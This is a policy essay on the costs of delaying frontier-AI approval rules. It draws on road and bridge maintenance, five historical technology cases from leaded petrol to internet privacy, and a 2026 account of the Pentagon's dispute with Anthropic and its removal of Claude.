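An average penalty can hide a sudden jump. Chang and colleagues score roads from 0 to 100. A main road that scores between 25 and 50 needs a thick new layer of asphalt, at $45 per square yard. Below 25, the agency has to rebuild the road at $81 per square yard. Suppose that a mile of road 24 feet wide (14,080 square yards) scores 31 today and loses three points a year, a rate made up for this example:

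| Years of delay | Score | Work needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | New asphalt layer | $634,000 |
| 1 | 28 | New asphalt layer | $634,000 |
| 2 | 25 | New asphalt layer | $634,000 |
| 3 | 22 | Rebuilding | $1,140,000 |

The first two years of delay add no cost and save some interest, but the third adds about $507,000. If a quarter of an agency's roads reached the point where the cost jumps within five years, and the cost of the rest stayed the same, the agency's average cost would rise by 20%. A figure like the one from Cambridge Systematics could therefore describe a network in which most delays were harmless and a few were very expensive.

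Whether to wait another year depends on how well the agency knows the road's condition. At 4% interest, a year's delay saves about $25,000, or 5% of $507,000, so waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of crossing the line that year is below 5%. An engineer may be confident of that after measuring the road last month, but should not be when relying on a five-year-old survey.

A government that postpones the approval rule is more like the second engineer. Delay may do little harm for some time and then a great deal at once, for instance when a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model. Officials have no score to measure how close they are to that point.

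### The Fern Hollow Bridge

At about 6:37 a.m. on 28 January 2022, the Fern Hollow Bridge in Pittsburgh fell about 100 feet into the park below. A bus and four cars were on it, and a fifth car drove off the end after the collapse began. Two people suffered serious injuries. NTSB's *Collapse of the Fern Hollow Bridge, Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania, January 28, 2022* (2024), a synopsis of the National Transportation Safety Board's investigation, explains how it happened:

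1. The bridge's drains clogged, so water ran down its steel legs and collected with debris at the bottom.
2. The steel had no paint and relied on a protective layer of rust, which could not form under the wet debris.
3. Corrosion ate into the legs and into the plates that tied them together.
4. The tie plate on the southwest leg failed. No other part could take over its load, so the leg gave way and the bridge came down.

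Inspectors repeatedly recommended maintenance and repairs in their reports from 2005 to 2021, but the city failed to act on several of the recommendations. The safety board concluded that repairing or reinforcing the leg could have prevented the collapse.

The city therefore knew that the bridge needed repairs, but not that it needed to be closed. Inspectors measured the steel without cleaning off the corrosion, and they failed to identify the legs as parts whose failure could bring the bridge down. If they had done so, the repairs would probably have received the most urgent priority code, which calls for action within seven days. A 2014 calculation of how much weight the bridge could carry also contained several errors, including one in the thickness of the asphalt on the deck, which was nearly double what the inspection reports indicated. A correct calculation would have required the city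 to close the bridge. Pennsylvania's transport department did not supervise the city's inspection programme closely enough.

The Pittsburgh bridge collapse shows that people can report a danger for years without anyone fixing it. One case cannot show how often neglect leads to collapse, especially since accident investigators study the bridges that fall and not the neglected ones that stay up. After the collapse, Pittsburgh hired more bridge staff and simplified how it funds repairs. The safety board asked the state to publish yearly figures on how many recommendations bridge owners complete.

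This is a warning about AI laws that rely mainly on audits, monitoring and incident reports. Such laws would be worth having and would give governments information they now lack. But Pittsburgh had plenty of inspection reports. A monitoring law for frontier AI should also specify who has to respond to a serious finding, how quickly, and what happens to the model if nobody does. Public bodies may also lack the staff to enforce those deadlines.

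### When it makes sense not to repair

Some of the work in a backlog ought to be there. GAO's 2023 report gives several examples of sensible deferral:

- **Hoover Dam:** officials put off work on the spillway gates because the water behind the dam had fallen so low that they were unlikely to need the gates for the foreseeable future.
- **Brookhaven National Laboratory:** managers did only essential maintenance on the building that housed a retired steam plant, because they planned to demolish it.
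- **Folsom Dam:** the shutters that control the temperature of released water were long past their design life but still worked. Officials judged the risk of failure low and intended to replace them within five years.

*Strategic Scheduling of Infrastructure Repair and Maintenance*, a study for Indiana's transport department, points out that repairing something too early can also waste money. In all three of GAO's examples, officials had a specific reason to wait and could check whether it still held. At Hoover Dam, for example, they can see whether the lake is rising and repair the gates if it is.

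A planned sale is another good reason to defer maintenance, since the government does not have to repair a building it no longer owns. But this holds only if the building sells, and neglect can prevent that. The Public Buildings Reform Board found that heavy repair needs made some federal buildings difficult or impossible to sell, and that others had deteriorated so far that a buyer would have to demolish them.

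Delay can also use up the money for repairs. By 2023, the garage of the Minton-Capehart Federal Building had needed a major renovation for more than a decade, and GSA had spent $1.6 million on netting, controlled demolition and other temporary work. Unhappy tenants were considering leaving. GSA pays for much of its work out of rent, so each departure leaves it less able to repair the building. GSA also needs Congress to authorise any repair above about $4 million, and its head blames that rule for delaying the work. In the economic models, a government that waits may lose the power to act, and in this case waiting helps cause that loss.

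For the approval rule, writing a detailed test for a model that its developer will soon retire comes closest to repairing a building before its demolition. An agency can sensibly leave out tests that apply only to the current models. But it will need a legal right to demand test results, a trained staff and a duty to report accidents whatever the next models look like, so waiting for those models is no reason to put these measures off.

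Officials who postpone part of a rule should also be able to say what they are waiting for and how they will know it has happened. They could wait for a named laboratory to finish a particular test, but not for the technology to stabilize, because nobody could tell when it had.

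## Histories of earlier technologies

Engineers can estimate the cost of neglecting a road by comparing it with thousands of similar roads. New technologies have too few comparable cases for this, but historians can trace one decision over fifty years, often through private letters, and find out whether a government's reasons for waiting proved correct.

The five cases are leaded petrol, missiles with several warheads, recombinant DNA, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and the commercial internet. For each, it helps to know what people understood when they decided, what they postponed, what became harder afterwards, and what anyone learned in the meantime.

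### Leaded petrol

In December 1921, engineers at General Motors discovered that a few grams of tetraethyl lead in a gallon of petrol would stop an engine from "knocking", which happens when fuel burns too fast under pressure. This let manufacturers build more powerful engines. The leaded fuel went on sale in February 1923.

Government scientists had doubts before then, as Rosner and Markowitz show from letters in *A 'Gift of God'?*. In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets, and an assistant surgeon general proposed experiments. The director of the division that would have run them objected that they might take a year and that ordinary use would show whether there was a risk. He suggested relying on the industry for data, but the industry had none. Thomas Midgley, whose team had found the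 additive, told the Surgeon General that his company had considered the question seriously but had done no experiments.

A year seemed too long to wait for evidence. The first federal limit on lead in petrol to protect health came 51 years later.

General Motors then paid the US Bureau of Mines to study the fuel. The bureau agreed not to issue press reports during the work. In June 1924 the company obtained the right to comment on manuscripts before publication, and soon afterwards the new Ethyl Corporation, which sold the fuel, obtained the right to approve them. Of the 49 men who worked on the additive at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey, five died and 35 others fell severely ill in late October 1924. The bureau published reassuring findings the day after the fifth death. New York City, Philadelphia and several other places banned sales anyway.

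Ethyl suspended sales on 5 May 1925, and on 20 May the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, gathered executives, doctors and trade unionists in Washington. The U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925) record the debate. Cumming began by admitting that no federal law let his service control tetraethyl lead, even if it proved harmful. He could investigate and inform the public, but only states and cities could restrict it.

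Alice Hamilton of Harvard, a leading authority on industrial poisons, told the conference that lead builds up slowly in the body and seldom causes striking symptoms. Frank Howard, speaking for Ethyl, called the additive an "apparent gift of God" that would save petroleum, and thought it would be a blunder to give it up merely out of fear.

The doctors disagreed about how to learn more. Two proposed that a committee of experts study the hazard and that sales stop until it reported. Pennsylvania's chief of industrial hygiene objected that if nobody made or sold the fuel, the committee would have no exposed workers to examine. This is the argument for learning by doing. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, immediately replied that investigators could supply the fuel to a number of garages for an experiment while sales to the public stayed suspended. Guerreiro and colleagues' limited trial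 is similar.

Ethyl's representatives complained that the conference's wording implied a threat, since the company had already stopped selling voluntarily. The final resolution called that decision wise and asked that public money pay for the research, but it did not ask for a halt.

### The 1926 decision and what followed

The Surgeon General's committee (1926) had about seven months for its work. Its doctors examined 252 men without knowing which had worked with leaded petrol. One test measured the lead in their stools, and the table shows how many men had more than 0.3 milligrams of lead per gram of ash.

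| Group | Men | Share above 0.3 mg |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers using unleaded petrol | 36 | 6% |
| Drivers using leaded petrol | 77 | 2% |
| Garage and filling-station workers, unleaded | 21 | 6% |
| Garage and filling-station workers, leaded | 57 | 15% |
| Workers in two factories with known lead dust | 61 | 83% |

The drivers showed no effect and the garage workers showed a slight one, although the 6% figure represents only about one man out of 21. On 17 January 1926 the committee reported that there were "at present no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded petrol, provided that proper regulations controlled its sale and use.

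None of the 134 men exposed to leaded petrol had a clear case of lead poisoning, but a sample that small is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.2%, the usual 95% confidence limit. Grace Burnham of the Workers' Health Bureau had told the 1925 conference that more than 750,000 people drove for a living or worked in garages and filling stations, and 2.2% of them would be over 16,000 people. The committee did not make this calculation, but it warned that it had studied few men for a short time, that wider use might prove more hazardous, and that even slight storage of lead might eventually cause chronic disease. It urged Congress to pay for further research.

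The committee's verdict was defensible as a provisional one, since its members could not have foreseen everything. They studied only adult men, and the most serious harm turned out to be to children's brains. According to *Lead in Air, Soil, and Blood*, few laboratories could measure small enough quantities of lead until the late 1960s and early 1970s. The first convincing evidence of lower IQ at fairly low exposures came in 1979, according to *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures*.

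Rosner and Markowitz found that the government never carried out the further research that was meant to follow the provisional decision to allow leaded gasoline. Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical director, argued that the industry should pay for the research instead, and for about forty years it did. As a result, *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005) explains, Kehoe taught that lead in the body was natural and harmless below a certain threshold, and few scientists had the money to check. Clair Patterson, a geochemist, eventually challenged this view after he kept finding lead contamination in his samples while trying to measure the age of the Earth. In 1965 he reported that the air of the northern hemisphere held about 1,000 times the natural amount of lead.

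Gans argues for faster adoption of AI on the assumption that use reveals harm. Millions of people used leaded petrol for four decades and learned little from it, because scientists paid by the industry did most of the research. Someone independent still has to collect the evidence that use creates.

Meanwhile, leaded petrol had spread to about 90% of the American market. Kovarik shows that alternatives existed in 1925, including blends with alcohol or benzene, and that company memos discussed them while executives told the public there were none. He writes that profits from leaded petrol ran into billions of dollars by the 1950s. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes an April 1925 speech in which Henderson predicted that poisoning would develop so gradually that the fuel would be "in nearly universal use before the public and the government awakens".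 His prediction was more or less the Collingridge dilemma, which Collingridge set out in a book 55 years later.

### The phase-out of lead

In *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, Bridbord and Hanson (2009) describe drafting the American rule as young officials at the new Environmental Protection Agency. Before 1970, they write, no federal agency had clear authority to protect the public from environmental hazards, so Congress had to create one. The agency proposed a limit in February 1972, revised it in January 1973 and, after a court ordered it to decide, issued the rule on 6 December 1973. The industry sued, and judges set the rule aside in January 1975, but the full appeals court restored it in March 1976.

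Even the federal health department opposed the rule, partly because its officials thought lead paint was the real problem. The 1973 oil embargo gave opponents another argument, because refiners would need more crude oil to make up for the missing lead. Industry witnesses said as many as 50 refineries might close. Only one refinery, which was small and old, closed supposedly because of the rule.

Entrenchment had therefore made the decision politically difficult, but carrying it out cost much less than the industry claimed. The government was also lucky that car makers were adopting catalytic converters to meet other pollution limits. Lead ruins these converters, so new cars needed unleaded petrol anyway.

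*Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* cites a survey from 1976 to 1980 in which nearly 80% of young American children had more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. Bridbord and Hanson report that the proportion above that level had fallen by 98% by 1999–2002. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996. UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) counts 117 countries still using it in 2002. Algeria was the last to stop selling it, in July 2021.

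The rule could stop new exposure but not undo past exposure. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimate that more than 170 million living Americans had high exposure as small children, and that by 2015 lead had reduced the population's total IQ by 824 million points. Some of that lead came from other sources, such as paint, and the total depends on a model of how lead affects intelligence. But preventing even a small fraction of the loss would have been a very large benefit.

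The 1926 report recommended allowing the fuel for now and continuing to study it. Allowing it required no further action, but the continued study needed money from Congress and never happened. A legislature that puts off the approval rule because the evidence is thin could avoid this mistake by funding independent research in the same bill and setting a date to review the results.

### Missiles with several warheads

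In the early 1960s, a long-range missile generally carried one warhead to one target. In August 1968 the United States began flight-testing missiles that could each hit several targets. After the main rocket burns out, a small powered stage changes course between releases to send each warhead to a different place. These warheads are called multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs.

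Experts saw early on that MIRVs could make war more likely. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 missiles with one warhead apiece, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying a missile in its silo. A surprise attack using all 1,000 missiles would destroy only 500 of the enemy's. If each missile carries three warheads, the attacker can target all 1,000 silos with 667 missiles and keep 333 in reserve, so each side would have a reason to fire first in a crisis.

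The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union opened in November 1969. The State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1969–1976, Volume XXXII* documents the nine months of preparation, when MIRVs were already controversial. *Diverting the Arms Race* describes a struggle between State Department supporters of a MIRV ban and opponents in the White House and the Pentagon. In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging President Nixon to propose that both countries suspend deployment of new strategic weapons.

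That month, the American negotiators proposed a ban on testing and deployment with on-site inspections, which Moscow was very unlikely to accept. The Soviet side proposed a ban on production and deployment that would still allow tests, so that it could catch up. Neither proposal led to an agreement. The United States deployed its first MIRVs in June 1970, while the talks continued.

The agreement the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972 limited missile launchers, as the Nixon Foundation's *A Glimpse of Nixon's Strategic Arms Concerns* (2016) notes, but not the number of warheads each missile carried. Over the 1970s the United States fitted 550 land-based missiles with three warheads each and 496 submarine missiles with about ten. Each of those 1,046 launchers had previously been able to strike only one target. With no increase in the number of launchers, they now carried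 roughly 6,600 warheads that could each be aimed separately.

A later ban was harder because it was harder to verify. Satellites can count silos but not the warheads under a missile's nose cone. Test flights are much easier to observe, since radar can track warheads as they separate. No general would rely on so intricate a device without testing it, so a test ban would in practice have banned the weapon, and each country could have checked compliance from outside the other's territory. Once a country had finished its tests, it could fit the warheads without another flight, and only an inspector at the missile could tell how many it carried.

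The easier version of the ban was therefore no longer possible once testing was complete, before most of the missiles were in place. Other controls remained possible. The second SALT treaty, signed in 1979 but never ratified, would have counted every missile of a type tested with MIRVs as carrying them, whether or not it did. The START treaty of 1991 provided for on-site inspections, which Moscow would not accept in 1970. A 1993 treaty would have abolished MIRVs on land-based missiles, but it never took effect.

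The Americans did learn something during the years of waiting. *Diverting the Arms Race* argues that Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger wanted to regain nuclear superiority and misjudged how fast the Soviet Union would produce its own MIRVs. The Soviet Union was testing them by 1973. One of the main reasons for the American MIRV programme had been to overwhelm Soviet missile defences. A treaty signed in May 1972 severely restricted those defences, but the programme went ahead anyway. Kissinger said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about the consequences a few years earlier.

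A ban may never have been possible. By the time the talks began, a ban on tests would have preserved an American lead, so the Soviet Union had little reason to accept one. The best time for a ban was probably before 1968, when neither country had tested the weapon and few people outside government had heard of it.

A government that postpones a rule can ask which easy ways of checking compliance will disappear while it waits. For the approval rule, one of these is to check the developer alone, while it still holds the only copy of a model's weights. Whether limits on AI can be verified is a separate question.

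### Recombinant DNA

In 1973, biologists worked out how to cut genes from one organism and copy them inside bacteria. In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and nine other scientists published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They asked colleagues everywhere to hold off on two types of this work until scientists had tried to evaluate the hazards. One was giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other was inserting DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer.

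Nobody had fallen ill. The signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had helped invent the technique and had much to lose from delay. The pause had no legal force, but scientists generally observed it.

The pause was also short. The *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* records that scientists met at Asilomar in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. They replaced the pause with precautions that depended on how risky an experiment seemed. Some were physical, such as sealed laboratories, and others were biological, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. *Asilomar Conference*, an encyclopedia entry, describes these precautions as the model for the guidelines that the US National Institutes of Health issued in June 1976.

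The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA research set four levels of physical containment and prohibited some experiments. In practice, scientists with NIH grants had to follow them, because the agency could withdraw their funding. Private companies followed them voluntarily.

Research continued under these conditions and produced evidence about the risks. Tests suggested that the standard laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli* could hardly survive in the human gut. In an experiment published in 1979, researchers inserted the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and gave them to mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. NIH relaxed its guidelines at the end of 1978 and several times afterwards, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary laboratory precautions.

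The restrictions hindered some research. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to copy the human insulin gene had to fly to a high-security laboratory in England to try it, and the experiment failed. A rival team working with the company Genentech built the gene from chemicals, a method the guidelines treated more leniently, and succeeded that year. American patients could buy the resulting insulin from 1982. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to think the whole episode was a mistake.

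Congress also deferred a decision on recombinant DNA, considering several bills in 1977 and 1978 and passing none. The deferral worked out well, since evidence soon showed that a strict law would have been unnecessary. Waiting was fairly safe because the NIH guidelines already covered most of the research. In 1926, by contrast, the federal government could only hope that the states would adopt precautions.

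The two cases also differ in who had a reason to produce evidence. Biologists wanted looser rules and had to persuade an agency that could refuse, so they did the experiments. Ethyl could sell its fuel without further research. Starting with a restriction can therefore speed up learning, if the work continues under supervision and the regulator is willing to revise the restriction. This is perhaps the best historical argument for adopting the approval rule early.

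The argument has limits. Genetic engineering had almost no industry behind it in 1974, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded much of the research, so a few scientists could agree on a pause and NIH could enforce the rules that followed. Frontier AI developers have investors and rivals to consider. The hazard from genetic engineering experiments also turned out to be small. If the experiments had shown a serious danger, the same scientists might have been slower to accept the results.

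### CFCs and the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were the standard gases in refrigerators and spray cans. Midgley, the engineer behind leaded petrol, led the team that introduced them in 1928 as a safe replacement for poisonous refrigerants. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* treats leaded petrol and CFCs as the same error, adopting an unproven technology without regard to its consequences. That is a little unfair in the case of CFCs, because they were safe to breathe in small amounts and nobody in 1928 would have thought to test their effects 20 kilometres up.

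In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and the chlorine they release destroys ozone. The ozone layer blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. They relied on chemistry and calculation because nobody had yet observed any damage.

The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, which cost little because other propellants existed. Most other uses of CFCs continued. In March 1985 governments agreed in Vienna to cooperate on research but did not commit to any cuts. Two months later, British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. Researchers disagreed about the cause, and some suspected unusual winds or the solar cycle.

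On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol while scientists still disputed the cause of the Antarctic ozone hole. The strongest evidence that chlorine was responsible came from research flights over Antarctica, which were still under way at the signing. Scientists announced the first results two weeks later.

The original Montreal Protocol was too weak to solve the problem. It required richer countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1998, but some of these gases last about a century in the air. Suppose the atmosphere holds twenty years' worth of emissions at the old rate and loses 1% of that each year. It then loses a fifth of a year's worth annually, while a 50% cut still leaves the world adding half a year's worth, so the amount in the air keeps rising.

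What rescued the treaty was its procedure for revision. From 1990, governments had to review the limits at least every four years in the light of new scientific and economic evidence. They could then tighten the limits on chemicals already covered by a two-thirds vote, if those voting in favour accounted for at least half of consumption. The new limits bound every member without another round of ratification. Adding a new chemical still required an amendment that each country had to ratify. The limits on CFCs for richer countries changed quickly:

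| Meeting | Required cut in the main CFCs |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 50% by 1998 |
| London, 1990 | 100% by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 100% by 1996 |

Waiting from 1974 to 1987 to limit CFCs did lasting harm, because the CFCs released in those years are still breaking down. Scientists expect the Antarctic ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition only around 2066. Acting early also had a drawback, because many of the chemicals that replaced CFCs turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016, governments amended the Montreal Protocol to reduce them.

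Negotiators of the Montreal Protocol had several advantages that nobody should expect with AI. A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they could hope to profit from the substitutes. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer members pay for the change. Perhaps most usefully, everyone could agree on what to count, since a ton of a particular CFC does the same damage wherever it is released.

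The revision procedure would be easier to copy. A legislature could pass a modest version of the approval rule, covering a few dangerous capabilities, and let a regulator raise the testing standard for those capabilities after each scientific review. The legislature would have to vote on any new kind of restriction, which might reassure opponents who fear that a small rule will grow. But four years between reviews would be much too long when developers replace their models within months.

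### The commercial internet

On 1 July 1997 the Clinton administration published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, which set out how the United States would treat business on the internet. It said that the private sector should lead, that governments should avoid undue restrictions, and that any necessary rules should be minimal, predictable and simple.

The administration knew that privacy would be a problem but preferred to let companies regulate themselves. It warned that if they failed, the government would face growing pressure to step in, but it set no deadline and did not say what would count as failure.

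In 1998 the Federal Trade Commission surveyed more than 1,400 websites and found that most collected personal information, while only about 14% of the commercial sites in its main sample told visitors anything about how they used it. Congress passed a law that year to protect the privacy of children under 13. In 2000 the commission reported that only a fifth of the sites in a new random sample even partly met its basic privacy standards, and a majority of its members asked Congress for a general privacy law. A new chairman dropped the request in 2001, preferring to enforce existing laws. By 2025 Congress had still not passed a general law.

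The government had said what it was waiting to see, and within three years surveys it paid for had shown it. The evidence came in time, but the government did not act. By the time politicians returned to the subject, users were used to free services, and many of the largest online companies made their money from advertising that relied on personal data. A privacy law would now have threatened these companies' main source of income, whereas in 2000 it would have been a nuisance.

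The hands-off policy also had large benefits. An entrepreneur could start an online shop or a search engine without asking permission, and many did. It is harder to say how much of the industry's success came from the policy. Europe had a data protection law from 1995 and produced fewer internet giants, but it also had less venture capital and a market divided by language. China produced several giants under heavy state control.

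Some of the best-known estimates of the economic costs of a binding rule came later, from Europe. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016 and applied from 25 May 2018, requires companies to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the regulation caused about a third of available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. Using a model of the market, they estimated that the regulation would reduce consumers' benefits from apps by about a third in the long run.

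Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that the estimate of departures was probably too high. The study had no control group of similar apps that the regulation did not affect, so it is difficult to separate the regulation's effects from those of anything else that happened in Google's store in 2018. The long-run estimate also comes from a model rather than from observing consumers, and would be smaller if the regulation caused less of the decline in new apps.

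The regulation was arguably meant to drive out some apps. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* notes that apps became less intrusive. Losing an app that existed mainly to harvest data may not be a great loss. Janßen and colleagues measured what consumers lost from having less choice, but not the value of the privacy they gained.

Even so, the study identifies a loss that supporters of regulation tend to overlook, which is the apps that developers never make. Those apps have no users to interview, so the loss is as easy to miss as the hidden liabilities of deferral. The figure of one third does not carry over to the approval rule, because the rule would apply to a few large developers instead of millions of small ones. But thousands of businesses build products on frontier models, and slow approvals would delay or prevent some of those products.

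The timing of the regulation may also have added to its cost, because developers who have already built an app around collecting data have to redesign it, while those who start after the law exists can plan for it. Studies of the app store cannot measure how much less the same rules would have cost in 1997, because there were no apps then.

### The limits of historical cases

People remember leaded petrol because it went badly. Suppose governments put off decisions on 100 new technologies, ten of which proved disastrous, and historians wrote about eight of the ten disasters but only nine of the 90 harmless cases. A reader of all 17 histories would conclude that waiting ends in disaster almost half the time, when the true rate is one in ten. These invented numbers illustrate a real bias, which a writer can make worse by choosing five cases with hindsight.

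When a legislature waits and the worry turns out to be groundless, few records remain, because there are no victims to interview and no lawsuits to make company letters public. The recombinant DNA bills that Congress didn't pass are fairly well documented only because the Asilomar conference became famous. Unnecessary rules can also go unnoticed, because people get used to them and seldom ask what they prevented.

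Even important episodes can be forgotten. Kovarik found that the lawyers in the 1970s lawsuit over leaded petrol knew nothing about the 1925 debate. When Chicago banned the fuel in 1984, the *New York Times* called the law the first of its kind, although the paper had reported on city and state bans in the 1920s.

No one can observe what would have happened if these decisions had not been deferred. If the United States had banned leaded petrol in 1926, refiners might have turned to alcohol, which would have been much better for children, but they might equally have used more benzene, which causes cancer. A ban on MIRVs might have collapsed within a few years, and an American privacy law in 2000 might have been so badly drafted that Congress repealed it.

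The five cases therefore cannot show how likely it is that deferring the approval rule will turn out badly. They are better evidence of how deferral goes wrong, because researchers can check each step against documents. People can already investigate whether the same steps are occurring with AI, for instance by finding out who pays for research on a model's harms and who can stop its publication. The letters that exposed Ethyl's control over government research became public decades too late to change the decision. Today's equivalents are AI companies' test results and internal messages, which a government can require the companies to hand over while they are still useful.

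## Observed dependence on deployed AI systems

A technology can be very widely used and still be fairly cheap to withdraw, as leaded petrol was. Most published figures on AI measure how many people use it, but a government that has deferred the approval rule also needs to know what those people would lose by stopping.

### How many people and organisations use AI

OpenAI said in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. A month later, Alphabet said Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users (PPC Land, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says*, October 2026). The two figures cannot be added, because many people use both and the companies count over different periods. Both figures also include occasional users, such as someone who sometimes asks for a recipe and could switch to a rival app in under a minute.

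Surveys of firms also measure whether AI is used, not how much firms depend on it. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20% of businesses with at least ten employees used some form of AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. In the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, about 18% of American firms reported using AI around the start of 2026. A shop that drafts its adverts with a chatbot counts the same as an insurer that could not process claims without AI. Both surveys also include older, specialised systems.

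GAO found 282 uses of generative AI at 11 US federal agencies in 2024, up from only 32 the year before. This count does not show which uses an agency could easily give up, though one government department has since had to find that out for its own.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude was the first model the Pentagon brought into its classified networks. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the relationship broke down. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not reliable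 enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in surveillance. The Pentagon held that no supplier should have a veto over military operations.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he said, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The second threat implied that the government needed Claude, even though the first treated it as too dangerous to keep. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products but gave the Pentagon and others in a similar position six months to do so. Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk in early March.

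The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. On 27 August the California court set aside the designation made under a 2010 law about sabotage by adversaries, finding that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that this designation rested on a broader 2018 law, which the majority thought covered any supplier able to manipulate its product to make it fail, whatever the supplier's motive.

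Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws, but the judges disagreed about what had happened. The appeals court thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

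The courts also considered different kinds of control over the model. The California court found that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a copy of Claude once it is running on military systems. The appeals court replied that Anthropic trains every new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use systems that "remain trapped in amber". Both points are correct, since a customer can keep an installed copy for as long as it likes but still depends on the supplier for the next version.

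### How long it took to remove Claude

Some civilian agencies stopped using Claude within days. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it on the day of the president's order, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. On 2 March, three days after the order, the health department told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". This suggests the department had no complete list of what relied on Claude.

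The Pentagon took much longer. Its chief digital officer said in March that it would need more than a month just to start replacing the Anthropic products in use in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) carried a Reuters report on what the change involved:

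- Some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel.
- Developers expected to lose the AI agents they had built to sift through data.
- Palantir, a software company, had to rebuild parts of Maven, the military's platform for intelligence analysis and targeting, because people had used Claude's coding tool to create many of its workflows.

The Pentagon took about seven months to remove Anthropic's tools, although the chief executive of one contractor had told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models by 10 September and that Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In early October, Prensa Libre carried a BBC report that the Pentagon had stopped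 using Anthropic's tools (*El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026).

That was just over a month after the Pentagon's own 180-day deadline. Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) noted that nobody had explained the delay. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean account of the BBC's story, attributed the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude.

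The removal was slow partly because it was technically difficult and partly because some staff deliberately delayed it. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to do the same because he expected a settlement. The removal might have been quicker if everyone had cooperated. On the other hand, the Pentagon had a large budget and several other developers eager to replace Anthropic, advantages that a hospital might not have.

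Nobody has published what the removal cost or how it affected the work. Michael said it had "been great" and that military users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT, but he had written the memorandum that justified the designation. Another official told Vincent that he could do four hours of work on government systems in 20 minutes at home with Claude. He blamed the difference mostly on the government platform, which did not let him build agents or connect the model to his email, so his account doesn't compare the models fairly either.

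The Pentagon replaced one frontier model with others, so its experience shows how hard it is to change suppliers, not how hard it would be to do without frontier AI. The government also did not abandon Anthropic entirely. The National Security Agency and NASA began using Claude Mythos in April, according to news reports that the California court cited. If a regulator refused to approve one developer's model while rivals had approved ones, users would face a similar but probably milder problem, since they could keep using the older model in the meantime. The comparison would not apply if the regulator refused to approve any developer's new models.

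### Redesigned work and lost skills

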